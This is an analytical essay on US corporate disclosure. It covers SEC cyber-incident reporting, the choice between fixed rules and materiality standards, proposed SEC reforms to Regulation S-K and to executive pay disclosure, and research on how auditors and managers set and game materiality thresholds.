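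The exchange may also have narrowed the test in practice. Debevoise now advises companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material impact. That threshold is stricter than the one the Supreme Court set. A company in AT&T's position that followed this advice could report under Item 8.01 or not report at all, even if it believed investors would think the news important.

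### Over-reporting, early warning or avoidance

The early filings look like defensive over-reporting. A company that reports too late risks an SEC investigation and lawsuits, while one that reports an attack needlessly suffers some embarrassment. Greenberg Traurig suspected that companies were afraid of being second-guessed, and the speed of the filings fits this. Seventeen reports in five months, from several thousand public companies, were too few to bury investors in trivial information. But they made a filing under Item 1.05 less informative, because investors could no longer assume that the company had decided whether the incident was material.

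Item 8.01 can give investors a useful early warning because a company can report an attack before it knows how bad the attack is. By February 2025, three companies had done this and later filed under Item 1.05. One eventually reported a material impact on its business and results. Another reported a material impact on its operations but not on its overall finances. The third expected no material financial impact but listed risks such as lawsuits and changes in customer behaviour, much as AT&T might have done.

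Item 8.01 also makes it easier to avoid the decision. It has no deadline and no required contents, and Greenberg Traurig found the reports under it considerably shorter. Gerding wrote in a footnote that a company that files there must still decide, without unreasonable delay, whether the incident is material. But it need not publish a decision that the incident is immaterial. If the pump maker reported an attack under Item 8.01 and then said nothing more, investors could not tell whether the finance chief had weighed the evidence or had never returned to the question.

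At most five of the 50 companies that had used Item 8.01 by May 2026 went on to file under Item 1.05. Either most of the attacks turned out to be minor, or most companies avoided deciding whether they were material. Dated records of when and why each company decided could show which explanation is right, but Item 1.05 does not require companies to publish them. Greenberg Traurig noticed a similar gap in the amended reports, which are due within four business days of the company learning something new. Companies don't say when they learned it, so outsiders can't check whether they were on time. As of May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report, according to Compliance Hub. That could mean that companies are punctual, or that a deadline is hard to enforce when it starts from a private decision.

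The figures leave out every incident that a company did not disclose. Some companies will have decided, rightly or wrongly, that an attack was immaterial, and others will have put off deciding or never noticed the attack. The seventy-four companies counted over nearly two and a half years might be most of those with a serious incident or a small fraction of them. Estimating the share would require a list of incidents from other sources, such as ransom demands, insurance claims or companies' confidential reports to regulators, and a judgment about which were material.

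### Repeal or keep

The trade groups behind the SIFMA letter petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, and repeated the request in April 2026. In most of the letter, they criticize a companion rule, Item 106, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. The groups argue that this rule singles out one kind of risk, takes up security staff's time and shows attackers who does what. They also point out that banks already report incidents confidentially to their regulators, and that a requirement to report confidentially to the government's cybersecurity agency is coming.

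The groups argue that without Item 1.05, companies would still disclose material incidents in their quarterly and annual reports and under Item 8.01. According to Free Writings' summary, they also argue that another SEC rule, Regulation FD, would stop companies from telling only selected investors. If the SEC won't repeal the rules, the groups want it to limit reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, as the bank regulators' rule does.

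The weakness in this argument is that Item 8.01 is voluntary. After *Macquarie*, silence alone is not fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). Without Item 1.05, a company hit by a serious attack could often lawfully keep quiet until its next regular report, as long as it sold no shares and made no statements in the meantime. Regulation FD would stop it from telling only a favoured fund manager but would not require it to tell the public. Confidential reports to regulators help contain attacks, but they don't help investors who are deciding whether to sell.

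The groups could answer that companies already make most of their reports voluntarily (50 of the 79 filings in the May 2026 count). But some of those companies probably filed early under Item 8.01 because they feared missing the Item 1.05 deadline, so voluntary reports might decline if the mandatory report were eliminated.

The groups' security argument is stronger, and the SEC conceded part of it when it narrowed what companies must disclose. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the groups also want Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information confidentially. One commenter had warned the SEC that companies would share less if others could later use the information to question their disclosure decisions. The filing counts don't show whether this has happened.

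Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the rule in 2023, and banks were still lobbying for its repeal in June 2026. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that the SEC has since proposed cutting what companies disclose about executive pay. But the SEC has apparently not proposed repealing Item 1.05, and the four-day deadline still applies.

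## Fixed triggers compared with case-by-case judgment

The deadline for reporting a cyberattack on Form 8-K starts when the company judges the attack to be material, but for most other events on the form it starts when the event happens. If the pump maker's finance chief resigns on a Monday, the company has until Friday to report it, and nobody has to decide whether investors would care. The Supreme Court refused to let a bright-line rule define materiality, but the SEC uses bright-line rules for much of what companies must disclose to investors.

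### Lines drawn in advance

| Subject | Trigger | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with insiders | More than $120,000, where a director, senior executive, large shareholder or close relative has a material interest | The company describes the deal to shareholders |
| Executive perks | $10,000 or more in total for one executive in a year | The company discloses them |
| Large shareholdings | More than 5% of a class of voting shares | The investor reports the stake, within five business days if it wants influence over the company |
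| Acquisitions | The business bought is more than 20% of the buyer's size on any of three tests | The buyer publishes a year of the business's audited accounts, or two years above 40% |
| Listed events | For example, a change of control, a director's departure or a new auditor | The company files Form 8-K within four business days |

The three acquisition tests compare the price with the buyer's market value, the target's assets with the buyer's, and the target's income with the buyer's. Suppose a pump maker with a market value of $1 billion and assets of $500 million pays $150 million for a valve company with assets of $130 million. The price is 15% of the pump maker's market value, but the valve company's assets are 26% of the pump maker's, so the pump maker has to publish the valve company's accounts.

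The company must tell shareholders about the $150,000 payment because it is above the disclosure threshold for insiders' deals and the finance chief's husband owns the firm that received it. This rule would not have required the company to disclose a payment of $115,000.

The rules on insiders' deals and perks are part of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what public companies must disclose outside their financial statements. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group with members from finance, business, law and universities, puts the list at 300 pages and more than 100 items in *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026). Companies must answer the large majority of the items whether or not the answer is material. This is meant to make reports comparable and reduce the chance that a company leaves out something important.

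### What a rule costs and what a standard costs

Lawyers have long argued about whether rules or standards are better in general. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, made the question more tractable by asking when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this before anyone acts when they write a rule, but leave it to a court or regulator afterwards when they write a standard. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, while standards usually take more work to use, because everyone subject to a standard has to predict what a judge would decide, and the judge then has to decide it.

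Suppose it costs $5 million to write a rule for some kind of event, counting the time of everyone the SEC consults, and $1 million to write a standard. Checking an event against the rule costs $100 in staff time, while judging it under the standard costs $5,000 in lawyers' time and meetings. The rule costs $4 million more at the start but saves $4,900 per event, so it becomes cheaper after about 820 events. The several thousand public companies will probably have that many departures of directors and senior executives within a year.

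Merger talks are much less common and differ far more from one another. A rule that gave the right answer for all of them would have to account for the size of both companies, the state of the talks, the likely price and much else. If that rule cost $200 million to write, it would need more than 40,000 sets of merger talks to pay for itself. A cheap rule, like the Third Circuit's, is often wrong. The argument for using a rule instead of a standard is therefore stronger when cases are frequent and similar.

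Rules also influence behaviour more reliably when they are easy to look up, whereas a standard can't guide people who don't know how a court will later apply it. An investor with 4.9% of a company knows what buying more shares will trigger, but a chief executive wondering whether early merger talks are material may guess rather than pay for a legal opinion.

Kaplow separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law is. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. The insiders' limit, for example, already varies for smaller companies, which must use 1% of their average total assets if that is below $120,000. A standard can also be crude, if judges look at only one or two features of each case. When people object that a rule catches too much or too little, the problem is often that the rule is too simple. More detail would partly solve it, but would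 have drawbacks of its own.

Securities law roughly follows the pattern. It sets rules for executive departures, changes of auditor and 5% stakes, and standards for merger talks and cyberattacks. It also sets a rule for perks, although it isn't especially hard to decide whether shareholders would care about a company jet. The cost comparison above assumes that whoever applies the standard is trying to get the right answer. Executives have an interest in finding their own perks unimportant, which is a separate reason to fix the trigger in advance.

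### When prediction becomes cheap

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a huge set of simple commands covering every situation, which they call "micro-directives". For example, a legislature might set a target for road deaths, and each driver would see a speed limit on the dashboard that changed with the weather, the time of day and the driver's experience. In Kaplow's terms, the machine would do the work of writing detailed rules, and the driver would still get a command that takes almost no effort to follow.

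Casey and Niblett are right that costs are falling. Software can now compare a contract with a list of qualitative factors for very little money, so a first pass at applying a judgment standard costs less than it did in 1992. That should make standards practical for some frequent events that previously needed a rule.

Endicott and Yeung (2021) object in *The death of law* that such personalised commands conflict with the rule of law, the ideal that laws should be public, general and known in advance. Nobody could read a list of separate commands for every person and occasion, or easily tell whether a neighbour got a gentler one for a good reason.

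A machine that sets speed limits can learn from crash records, but one that judges materiality has no similar record of what a reasonable investor would have considered important. The closest substitute is share price movement, and training a machine on that would revive the Third Circuit's price rule, which misses lies that keep the price from moving. Somebody would first have to state the goal precisely, which the courts have avoided doing for fifty years. The company would also supply the machine's facts, so a finance chief who wanted a particular answer could leave some out.

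### Four ways of mixing the two

Many disclosure rules combine a fixed trigger with judgment. They do this in four main ways:

| Mixed form | Example | Where judgment comes in | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number as a first assumption, with an override | 5% of profit under Bulletin 99 | Special circumstances can make a smaller error material | Small errors whose circumstances nobody examines |
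| A list of events to report whatever their size | A finance chief's departure, or any fraud by senior managers | Mostly when the lawmaker writes the list | Important events that are not on the list |
| A fixed floor with judgment above it | Insiders' deals over $120,000 | In deciding whether the insider's interest is material | Important deals below the floor |
| A fixed item that may be dropped if immaterial | The "materiality overlay" under discussion at the SEC | In deciding whether to leave the answer out | Answers the company would rather not give |

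Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment also differ in what a reader can infer from silence. Under a fixed trigger, if the pump maker has filed nothing about its finance chief, an investor can assume that the finance chief still works there. If a company may leave out items it considers immaterial, an investor can't tell whether silence means that nothing happened or that the company thought the event unimportant.

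A list needs a catch-all for events its drafters did not foresee. In securities law, Rule 12b-20 does part of that job by requiring companies to add whatever material information is necessary to keep their required statements from being misleading. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation overstates the rule when it describes it as requiring companies to disclose material information whether or not an item requires it. The rule deals with half-truths, and after *Macquarie* a company that omits a whole subject may not have told a half-truth.

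### The review of Regulation S-K

The SEC is now trying to make many fixed disclosure requirements depend more on judgment. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins opened a review of the whole regulation on 13 January 2026. He said it had grown far larger and now drew out a great deal of immaterial information. He asked for comments by 13 April, and more than 100 letters arrived.

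In a speech the following month, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins gave examples of fixed items that he thought had gone wrong. For a document it files in 2026, a company must still find out how many of its shares are owned by a chief executive who left in 2025. The rule on insiders' deals covers all of an executive's in-laws, however distant. Atkins suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, asking instead whether the executive had shared a Thanksgiving meal with them in the past year. This test illustrates Kaplow's point about detail, because it replaces a simple rule with a more accurate one that is harder to check.

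Several law firms proposed a more general solution in their letters, called a materiality overlay. It would let companies omit any information an item calls for if it is not material. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation suggests adding one provision to the first section of the regulation that would apply to every item. The idea goes back at least to 2015. Some of its supporters would exempt executive pay from the overlay.

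In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, a July speech to corporate governance professionals, Atkins (2026) said that an overlay "may be helpful". He reasoned that the SEC cannot write items that will be material for every company, and that items useful today may become useless as businesses change. Investors who want more could press companies for it, as they already do with performance figures that no rule requires. Atkins also takes materiality to concern only financial returns, so the overlay would let companies omit more.

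The overlay would save companies less work than it seems to. The Committee points out that companies must have procedures for collecting any information they might need to disclose. They would still have to gather the information for each item, and then pay somebody to decide whether it was material. The Committee therefore also wants the SEC to delete items that are immaterial for most companies. It would keep the rest of the list, because standard items help investors find information and compare companies.

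### The executive pay proposal

On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed its largest change so far, to the rules on executive pay. SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), the formal release, gives the aims as more principles-based requirements and a lighter burden on companies, while investors keep the material information. The SEC (2026) summarised the main changes and its reasons in an announcement the same day:

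| Fixed item | Now | Proposed | The SEC's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose pay to report | Usually five or more executives | Usually two, the chief executive and finance chief | Their pay is generally the most material because of their roles |
| Perks | $10,000 in total | $150,000 in total, with trivial perks left out of the count | Less work for companies, while material perks stay visible |
| Main pay tables | Four | Three, including one that tracks share awards over time | Clearer presentation |
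| Written explanation of pay | 15 example topics | Three required topics | Less repetition and more focus on material information |
| Pay compared with performance | A complex calculation of pay "actually paid" | Total pay earned, with fewer performance measures | Simpler, while still meeting the statute |

The proposal would also change the stated goal of the disclosure rules. At present companies must disclose all compensation. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the new goal would be to give investors material information for assessing it. Companies would have to decide which miscellaneous payments matter, and the law firm advises them to document how they decided. Whether something is a perk at all would become a matter of reasonable, good-faith judgment. This is partly motivated by security concerns. Since 2006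 the SEC has treated guards at an executive's home as a perk, and Atkins argued in February that threats to executives have made that treatment outdated.

The proposal's two simplest changes would keep bright lines but redraw them, although the SEC describes it as a move towards principles. The perks limit would still be a dollar amount, but fifteen times higher. The new list of executives would be more of a fixed rule than the old one, because it depends only on job titles, while companies now have to work out each year which three other executive officers earned the most. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) notes that the SEC would also let companies choose how to value perks, for example by using the figures they already have for tax. That flexibility matters more when there is a limit, because the valuation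 method may decide whether an executive is above or below $150,000.

The savings may be smaller than the cut from five executives to two suggests. Treasury staff have told the SEC informally that a cap on tax deductions for executive pay will still cover the three next-highest earners, Morrison Foerster reports, so companies will have to identify them and calculate their pay anyway.

In May the SEC proposed another fixed threshold. Companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion, averaged over two years, would have much lighter disclosure duties, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). The SEC estimates that about 80% of public companies would qualify.

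None of this is in force, and companies must follow the current pay rules in 2027. If the SEC adopts the new rules that year, companies will first have to follow them in the documents they send shareholders in 2029.

### Too much information, or too little

Atkins relies on Justice Marshall's warning in *TSC* that shareholders could be buried under "an avalanche of trivial information". He cited it in January to support the review and quoted it at greater length in July.

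There is some evidence that too much disclosure overwhelms investors. The Committee cites Dyer and colleagues (2017), who found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to 50,000 in 2013 and became harder to read. It also cites You and Zhang (2009), who studied 24,269 annual reports. After the longer reports, share prices reflected only 56% of the relevant news at once and took the next twelve months to reflect the rest. They found no significant delay after the shorter ones. Other studies have linked longer reports to less accurate forecasts by analysts.

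These findings support the claim that long reports are hard to use, which is weaker than the claim that they are full of trivia. A bank with businesses in forty countries will write a longer report than a chain of bakeries and will also be harder to value, whatever the SEC requires. Dyer and colleagues did control for company size and complexity when they measured the growth in length, so new requirements probably explain part of it. But the Committee's inference that much of the extra text is immaterial rests partly on a lack of evidence that it helps investors. To show this directly, somebody would have to delete particular items and see whether investors did better.

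Business groups have welcomed the pay proposal. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026), Mike Flood called it long overdue, saying the current rules are so complex that they often obscure what executives earn. Morrison Foerster reports that investors who wrote to the SEC supported the current rules more than companies did, but many found it hard to follow a share award from grant to payout.

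Better Markets, a campaign group in Washington, objects that the SEC's proposal would let companies hide details of executive pay. Its director of securities policy, Benjamin Schiffrin, argues in *Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) that little is more material to shareholders than what their company's executives earn, because shareholders bear the cost.

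Even a small sum can matter to investors if it shows how an executive behaves. Suppose the pump maker's chief executive takes $140,000 of holiday flights on the company's plane. That is less than 0.2% of pre-tax profit, and the money alone would not change how any investor values the shares. But some would want to know that the chief executive treats the company's plane as a private one, just as the audit committee would want to know about the controller's $1,800 holiday. Under the proposal, the flights could go unreported, while today's rule on insiders' deals would require the company to describe a $125,000 contract with the chief executive's brother-in-law. It is hard to see why shareholders would care more about the contract.

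The Committee responds to worries about omission by arguing that markets and courts already punish it. Investors trade less in companies that disclose little, and they demand higher returns. This is plausible for companies that are secretive in general, but it works poorly for a single omitted fact, because investors can't mark down a share for something they don't know about. Lawsuits have the same weakness. Anyone can see when a company leaves a compulsory table blank, but when it omits something it judged immaterial, outsiders have to find out what that was before they can challenge the decision.

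### Whether companies use discretion

Atkins worries instead that companies will not omit enough. He told the audience in July that an overlay would shorten reports only if companies used it, and that he sometimes heard of companies keeping a disclosure just because a competitor had it. He warned of a "disclosure death spiral" and said that the SEC could not force companies to use its reforms.

The history of risk factors supports his view. In these sections, companies describe what could go wrong. The SEC requires only material risks and discourages generic ones. Atkins was a commissioner in 2005, when the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports, and he and his colleagues expected two or three pages. They are now among the longest sections. In 2020 the SEC tried again to shorten them by asking for a summary from any company whose section ran over fifteen pages. Some companies may have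 cut their sections to avoid writing a summary, but many more kept the long version and added one. The Committee reports that the average number of risk factors kept rising after 2020 and reached nearly 32 in 2023.

Some of that increase may reflect new risks, such as those from the pandemic and the war. But companies also have good reason to over-report, because investors increasingly sue over risks a company failed to mention, and a company is unlikely to lose a lawsuit for mentioning too many. Fear of lawsuits probably also led to the hasty cyberattack reports of early 2024. Atkins has suggested a published list of common risks that companies could refer to, or legal protection for companies that leave such risks out.

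Shareholder proposals are a second, weaker piece of evidence. Companies may exclude some of the proposals that shareholders put to annual meetings, on set grounds. They used to ask the SEC's staff for informal assurance before doing so, but the staff stopped answering most of these requests for the 2025–26 season. Critics feared that companies would exclude proposals wholesale, while others expected fear of lawsuits to stop them from excluding any. The overall exclusion rate was on course to match the year before. Atkins counts this as a success, but it also suggests that companies left to their own judgment mostly carry on as before. The comparison is loose because the staff withdrew their reassurance without giving companies any new grounds for exclusion.

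Morrison Foerster similarly expects that companies may keep reporting the pay of a highly paid president or a likely successor, because investors and the firms that advise them on voting will ask for it. The proposal would allow this if the company filled in all three tables for that person.

Deleting an item or raising its threshold will therefore probably shorten reports more than a materiality overlay, which lets companies omit immaterial answers. A company takes no legal risk by leaving out perks below a $150,000 threshold. Under an overlay, a company with a dull answer gains little by omitting it and may fear a lawsuit, so it will probably leave the answer in. A company with an embarrassing answer has more to gain. The overlay could then leave most reports as long as they are now but remove some of the passages that shareholders would most want to read. The SEC could reduce this risk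 by requiring companies to name each item they omit as immaterial. That would add a line per item and show investors what to ask about.

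## How consistent materiality judgments are, and how thresholds are gamed

Giving companies more discretion makes sense only if they and their auditors judge materiality well. That is hard to check, because a sensible exception and a bad judgment can look the same from outside. If two auditors examined the pump maker in the same year, and one set overall materiality at $3 million and the other at $6 million, an investor could fairly call them inconsistent. But if they examined two different pump makers, both might be right, since a factory fire might have made one company's profit a poor base for setting materiality. Public records almost never show two auditors judging the same accounts, so researchers mostly compare different companies and try to work out whether circumstances explain the differences.

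### The amounts auditors set

US auditors do not publish their materiality amounts, but the PCAOB sees them when it inspects an audit. In *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) used records from inspections between 2005 and 2015 to study 4,284 annual audits that the eight largest audit firms carried out at 2,150 companies.

About 60% of the auditors used pre-tax profit as the base, and their percentages averaged 5.31% with a standard deviation of 1.24 points (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors’ decision making*). If the percentages followed a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of these auditors used between 4.1% and 6.6%. For the pump maker, that would put the materiality threshold between $3.3 million and $5.2 million. The five errors on its auditor's list came to $4.2 million,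 so its accounts would be materially wrong under the lower threshold but acceptable under the higher one.

Pre-tax profit, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts auditors set for materiality, and the weight auditors gave to each depended on circumstances such as how well the company was doing. Choudhary and colleagues took this as evidence that auditors use judgment, which is probably right. But the 90% figure is weak evidence that auditors are consistent. Some public companies are thousands of times larger than others, so almost any formula that includes size would predict most of the variation in dollars. The remaining 10% could still reflect auditors who would set quite different amounts for the same company.

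The study's findings about consequences are more worrying. The researchers estimated a normal range for each company and looked at where the auditor's materiality amount fell within it. Large firms' manuals allow anything from 3% to 10% of pre-tax profit, so on that base alone the pump maker's range would be $2.4 million to $8 million, and $7.5 million would be a loose choice. Auditors with looser amounts worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. Companies with the loosest amounts were also more likely to have to restate their accounts later (correct and republish them). If auditors had chosen very loose amounts only where the accounts were unusually reliable, those companies should have restated less often.

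The PCAOB picks audits it thinks are likely to have problems, so the sample is not typical. Choudhary and colleagues tested for this bias and think their results hold more widely, though they could not rule out the bias entirely.

Agreement between auditors is easier to measure in a laboratory, where researchers can give everyone the same invented company. In one such experiment, experienced auditors agreed with each other more than inexperienced ones did, but they were not noticeably more consistent with their own earlier judgments. Shared habits could produce this agreement without making anyone more accurate. The AASB, Australia's accounting standard setter, reports that companies and auditors apply materiality largely mechanically, as a percentage of a figure such as total assets or revenue. It bases this on academic research and anecdotes from audit partners. Two auditors who apply the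 same percentage to the same figure will agree, but both will miss a small error that hides a missed forecast.

### Errors above the limit that managers called immaterial

Managers also have to judge whether errors they find in published accounts are material. Their reasoning is usually private, but it can become public when SEC staff ask a company to explain it in a comment letter. Between 2009 and 2015, companies corrected 2,748 errors that they had called immaterial. The staff asked about 116 of them. Eight of the replies remained confidential, and *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) analysed the other 108 exchanges.

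Six of the eight largest audit firms expect, suggest or require the use of 5% of pre-tax profit in their manuals. Yet in half of the 76 replies that stated the error as a percentage of earnings, the error was at least 23.7% in some quarter or year, and in three-quarters of them it was at least 7.9%. Managers did not seem to leave out the worst periods, since the quarters they omitted had, if anything, slightly smaller errors than the ones they included.

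These figures make managers look more reckless than they were, because the staff mostly ask about large or complicated errors and because 23.7% is for the worst single period. That period is often one in which the company earned very little, as the pump maker did in the year of the factory fire. When Acito and colleagues compared the whole error with a typical year's earnings over the previous three years, it averaged 4.6% for companies the staff questioned.

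Low earnings explained only about half of the quarters and years in which the error exceeded 5%. Part of the rest seems to come from leniency about errors in earlier years. The error exceeded 5% in 12.6% of years where companies corrected it through the current year's profit, and in 25.9% where they corrected earlier years' figures instead. A partner at a large audit firm told the researchers that auditors are easier on earlier years, citing the SEC's wish for fewer formal restatements. This leniency is hard to defend as an adjustment to circumstances, because an investor who bought shares in 2012 relied on that year's figures as much as a later investor relies on this year's.

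Managers' excuse that earnings were low was sometimes untrue. They claimed unusually low earnings or cash flow for 69 quarters and years. In 12 of these (17%), the figure was at least as high as its average over the previous three years, and the company was not close to breaking even. Comparing the figure with the periods immediately before and after gave 18 such cases (26%). A fast-growing company might have had reason to expect more than its past average, but growth can't plausibly explain all of these cases. The SEC's staff did not challenge any of them.

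Managers also compared the error with various other figures, making an average of 6.4 comparisons per reply. A few applied the 5% limit to assets or revenue, which allows much larger errors than applying it to earnings. For the median company in the sample, 5% of earnings was $3 million and 5% of assets was $84 million.

The staff challenged 17 of the 108 explanations. In ten cases they wanted more detail, and in seven they disagreed that the error was immaterial. They eventually accepted the company's view in four of those seven. In two of the others, they asked the company to file a public warning that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts. One did. The other only labelled its figures "revised", and the staff took no further action.

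The staff may have deferred this often because most of the explanations were sound, or because they don't want companies to restate their accounts over minor errors. But the pattern of challenges may encourage companies to leave out awkward factors rather than admit them. In 53% of the explanations that the staff challenged, the company admitted that one of the qualitative factors in Bulletin 99 applied, compared with 13% of those they left alone. Leaving a factor out made no measurable difference to whether the staff challenged the explanation. Seventeen challenges are too few to be sure of this pattern. Managers most often left out whether the item could be measured exactly, a factor that tends to count against them.

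### What investors make of the amounts

Materiality is supposed to reflect what investors think, so asking them might settle these disagreements. The UK and the Netherlands require auditors to publish their overall materiality, partly so that investors can judge how thorough the audit was. US and international standard setters decided not to require this.

Christensen and colleagues gave 246 professional investors in the US and UK a case about a fictional toolmaker. Each played a manager whose fund owned 3% of the company's shares or debt and who could change that stake to anywhere from 1% to 5%. Some saw an audit report that set materiality at 4% of pre-tax profit, some saw one that set it at 10%, and a control group saw no figure. Disclosing a materiality figure had no detectable effect on the stake investors chose. Those shown 10% chose slightly larger stakes than those shown 4% (3.50%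 against 3.28%), although a 10% threshold normally means a less thorough audit.

Two more experiments, with 91 British investors, tested whether a low limit had made investors think the company was risky. In one, the auditor reported greater risk at the company and either tightened the limit, as the standards recommend, or loosened it. The investors' answers were about the same in both cases. Asked which limit would do most to reduce the chance of missing a $5 million error at a company with a $100 million profit, only 44% of that group chose 4%, while 36% chose 10%. A 10% limit would be $10 million, so the auditor would not design tests to catch a $5 million error. Fewer than one in ten of the 91 investors answered all three questions of this kind correctly.

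In the main experiment, the investors put the right amount for the toolmaker at $28.6 million on average, or 9.8% of pre-tax profit, about twice the usual benchmark. This average is poor evidence of what amount investors would want, and so of whether auditors are stricter than investors need. The answer scale ran from zero to $58 million, so the average was almost exactly in the middle, where people often put their answer when they have no idea. Investors who had seen the 4% limit also tended to rate it as a little too high, but then suggested about 9% themselves. The experiment is good evidence that many professional investors don't understand audit materiality.

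### Small changes that companies report anyway

Companies are much more forthcoming about changes in their estimates. US accounting rules require a company to disclose a change in an estimate, such as how long its machines will last, if the effect is material. *Materiality Thresholds* (Chung, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,335 such disclosures by 2,050 companies from 2006 to 2016. The companies do not seem to have used 5% of pre-tax profit as their limit, since 58.7% of the disclosures were below it and the median was 3.4%. The number of disclosures also fell steadily between 4% and 6%, with no jump at 5%.

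Chung and colleagues conclude that companies give real weight to qualitative factors. Companies reported changes that raised profit at smaller amounts (median 3.1%) than changes that lowered it (median 4.0%), which fits this conclusion because investors have good reason to care about profit that comes from a changed assumption. But the data leave out the changes that companies kept quiet about, so nobody can say how many changes of 3.4% went unreported. A company may also disclose a small change because, unlike admitting an error, saying that a machine will last twelve years instead of ten isn't embarrassing.

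The differences between auditors are harder to explain. Among clients of the four largest firms, between 58.9% and 63.6% of disclosures were below 5%, compared with 43.6% among clients of smaller firms. Company size probably accounts for some of this gap, because larger companies reported relatively smaller changes and tend to use the largest firms.

### How companies game a threshold

Levitt worried about companies making deliberate errors just under a known limit. A cluster of errors just below 5% would be the most direct evidence of this, but the studies of disclosures cannot show one because they do not include errors that companies left uncorrected. The studies do suggest that 5% is a weaker boundary than people assume. In the comment letters, the chance that the SEC's staff would ask about an error did not jump at 5%. Managers also regularly argued that errors several times that size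 were immaterial, and a manager who can do that has little need to keep errors just under 5%.

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, came closer, again using the PCAOB's inspection records. They looked at whether managers made the corrections auditors proposed or left the errors in place, which auditors call waiving. Waived corrections were linked to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. They were also linked to material misstatements, and to more audit work, higher fees and more proposed corrections the following year. This could mean that managers keep the errors they find useful, or that badly run companies both miss their targets and keep poor accounts, although the second explanation would not account for auditors letting the errors stand. In an exploratory test, auditors were less likely to resign from companies that waived more. Perhaps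 leaving errors alone keeps the relationship friendly, or auditors allow it only for clients they already trust.

Companies can exploit the smallest errors through rounding. Suppose analysts expect the pump maker to earn $3.14 a share and its true earnings are 313.46 cents. That rounds down to $3.13, so the company misses the forecast. To round up, it needs another 0.04 cents a share, which on 20 million shares is $8,000 after tax, or about $10,000 before tax. That $10,000 is a twentieth of the clearly trivial amount, and the company could add it to profit by assuming that customers will return slightly fewer pumps. Any single case is nearly impossible to prove. Across thousands of companies, though, the practice would be detectable, because too few results would end in four-tenths of a cent and too many in five-tenths.

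Errors that offset each other give managers another way to game materiality thresholds. Messier and Schmidt (2018) cite research suggesting that auditors are more lenient about such errors, even when some are material individually. This leniency conflicts with the standards' warning against netting material errors.

Finally, a company can correct its past accounts quietly. A formal restatement requires a Form 8-K filing that warns investors not to rely on the old figures. If the company decides the error was immaterial to each earlier year, it can instead change the old figures the next time it publishes them, or include the whole correction in this year's profit. Acito and colleagues checked a sample of companies that changed their old figures this way. In 83% of cases, nothing on the face of the accounts marked the figures as changed, so an investor would have had to find the footnote.

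Quiet correction has a legitimate purpose. In the 2000s, regulators worried that too many small restatements were confusing investors and delaying more useful news. But quiet correction also lets a company avoid public embarrassment by calling an error immaterial, and the managers who decide whether it is material are often the ones who would be embarrassed.

### Who checks the judges

The auditor reviews management's judgment, but the company pays the auditor. The SEC's staff asked about only 4.2% of the corrections that companies called immaterial. The remaining check is the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors. Its reports on the six largest US firms, published on 13 August 2026, give the number of audits in which inspectors concluded that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion (PCAOB, 2026).

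Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports that the combined share of audits that inspectors faulted at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates were 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. At the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits. Across all 312 audits, the average was 13%, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

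*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that these firms cannot have improved so fast. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and then to 5%, and the article puts the odds of that last drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. The earlier trend would have put the four firms' combined rate at 14% to 17%. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms see their reports in draft and can ask the board to remove findings. Two of the four reports are dated 21 May, but PricewaterhouseCoopers' is dated 12 June and EY's 22 July, and the article suggests that these two were delayed while the board considered objections.

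The article admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and some evidence points the other way. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that George Botic, then acting chair, told investors in September 2025 that early results showed fewer flaws than in 2024. Botic credited the firms' efforts over several years. The new chair did not take office until February 2026, so the decline probably began before the new board could have softened any findings, although Botic's remarks don't reveal how large it was at that stage. The odds calculation also assumes that inspectors picked similar audits each year. They choose audits by risk, so an easier selection could lower the rate without better auditing or weaker inspections.

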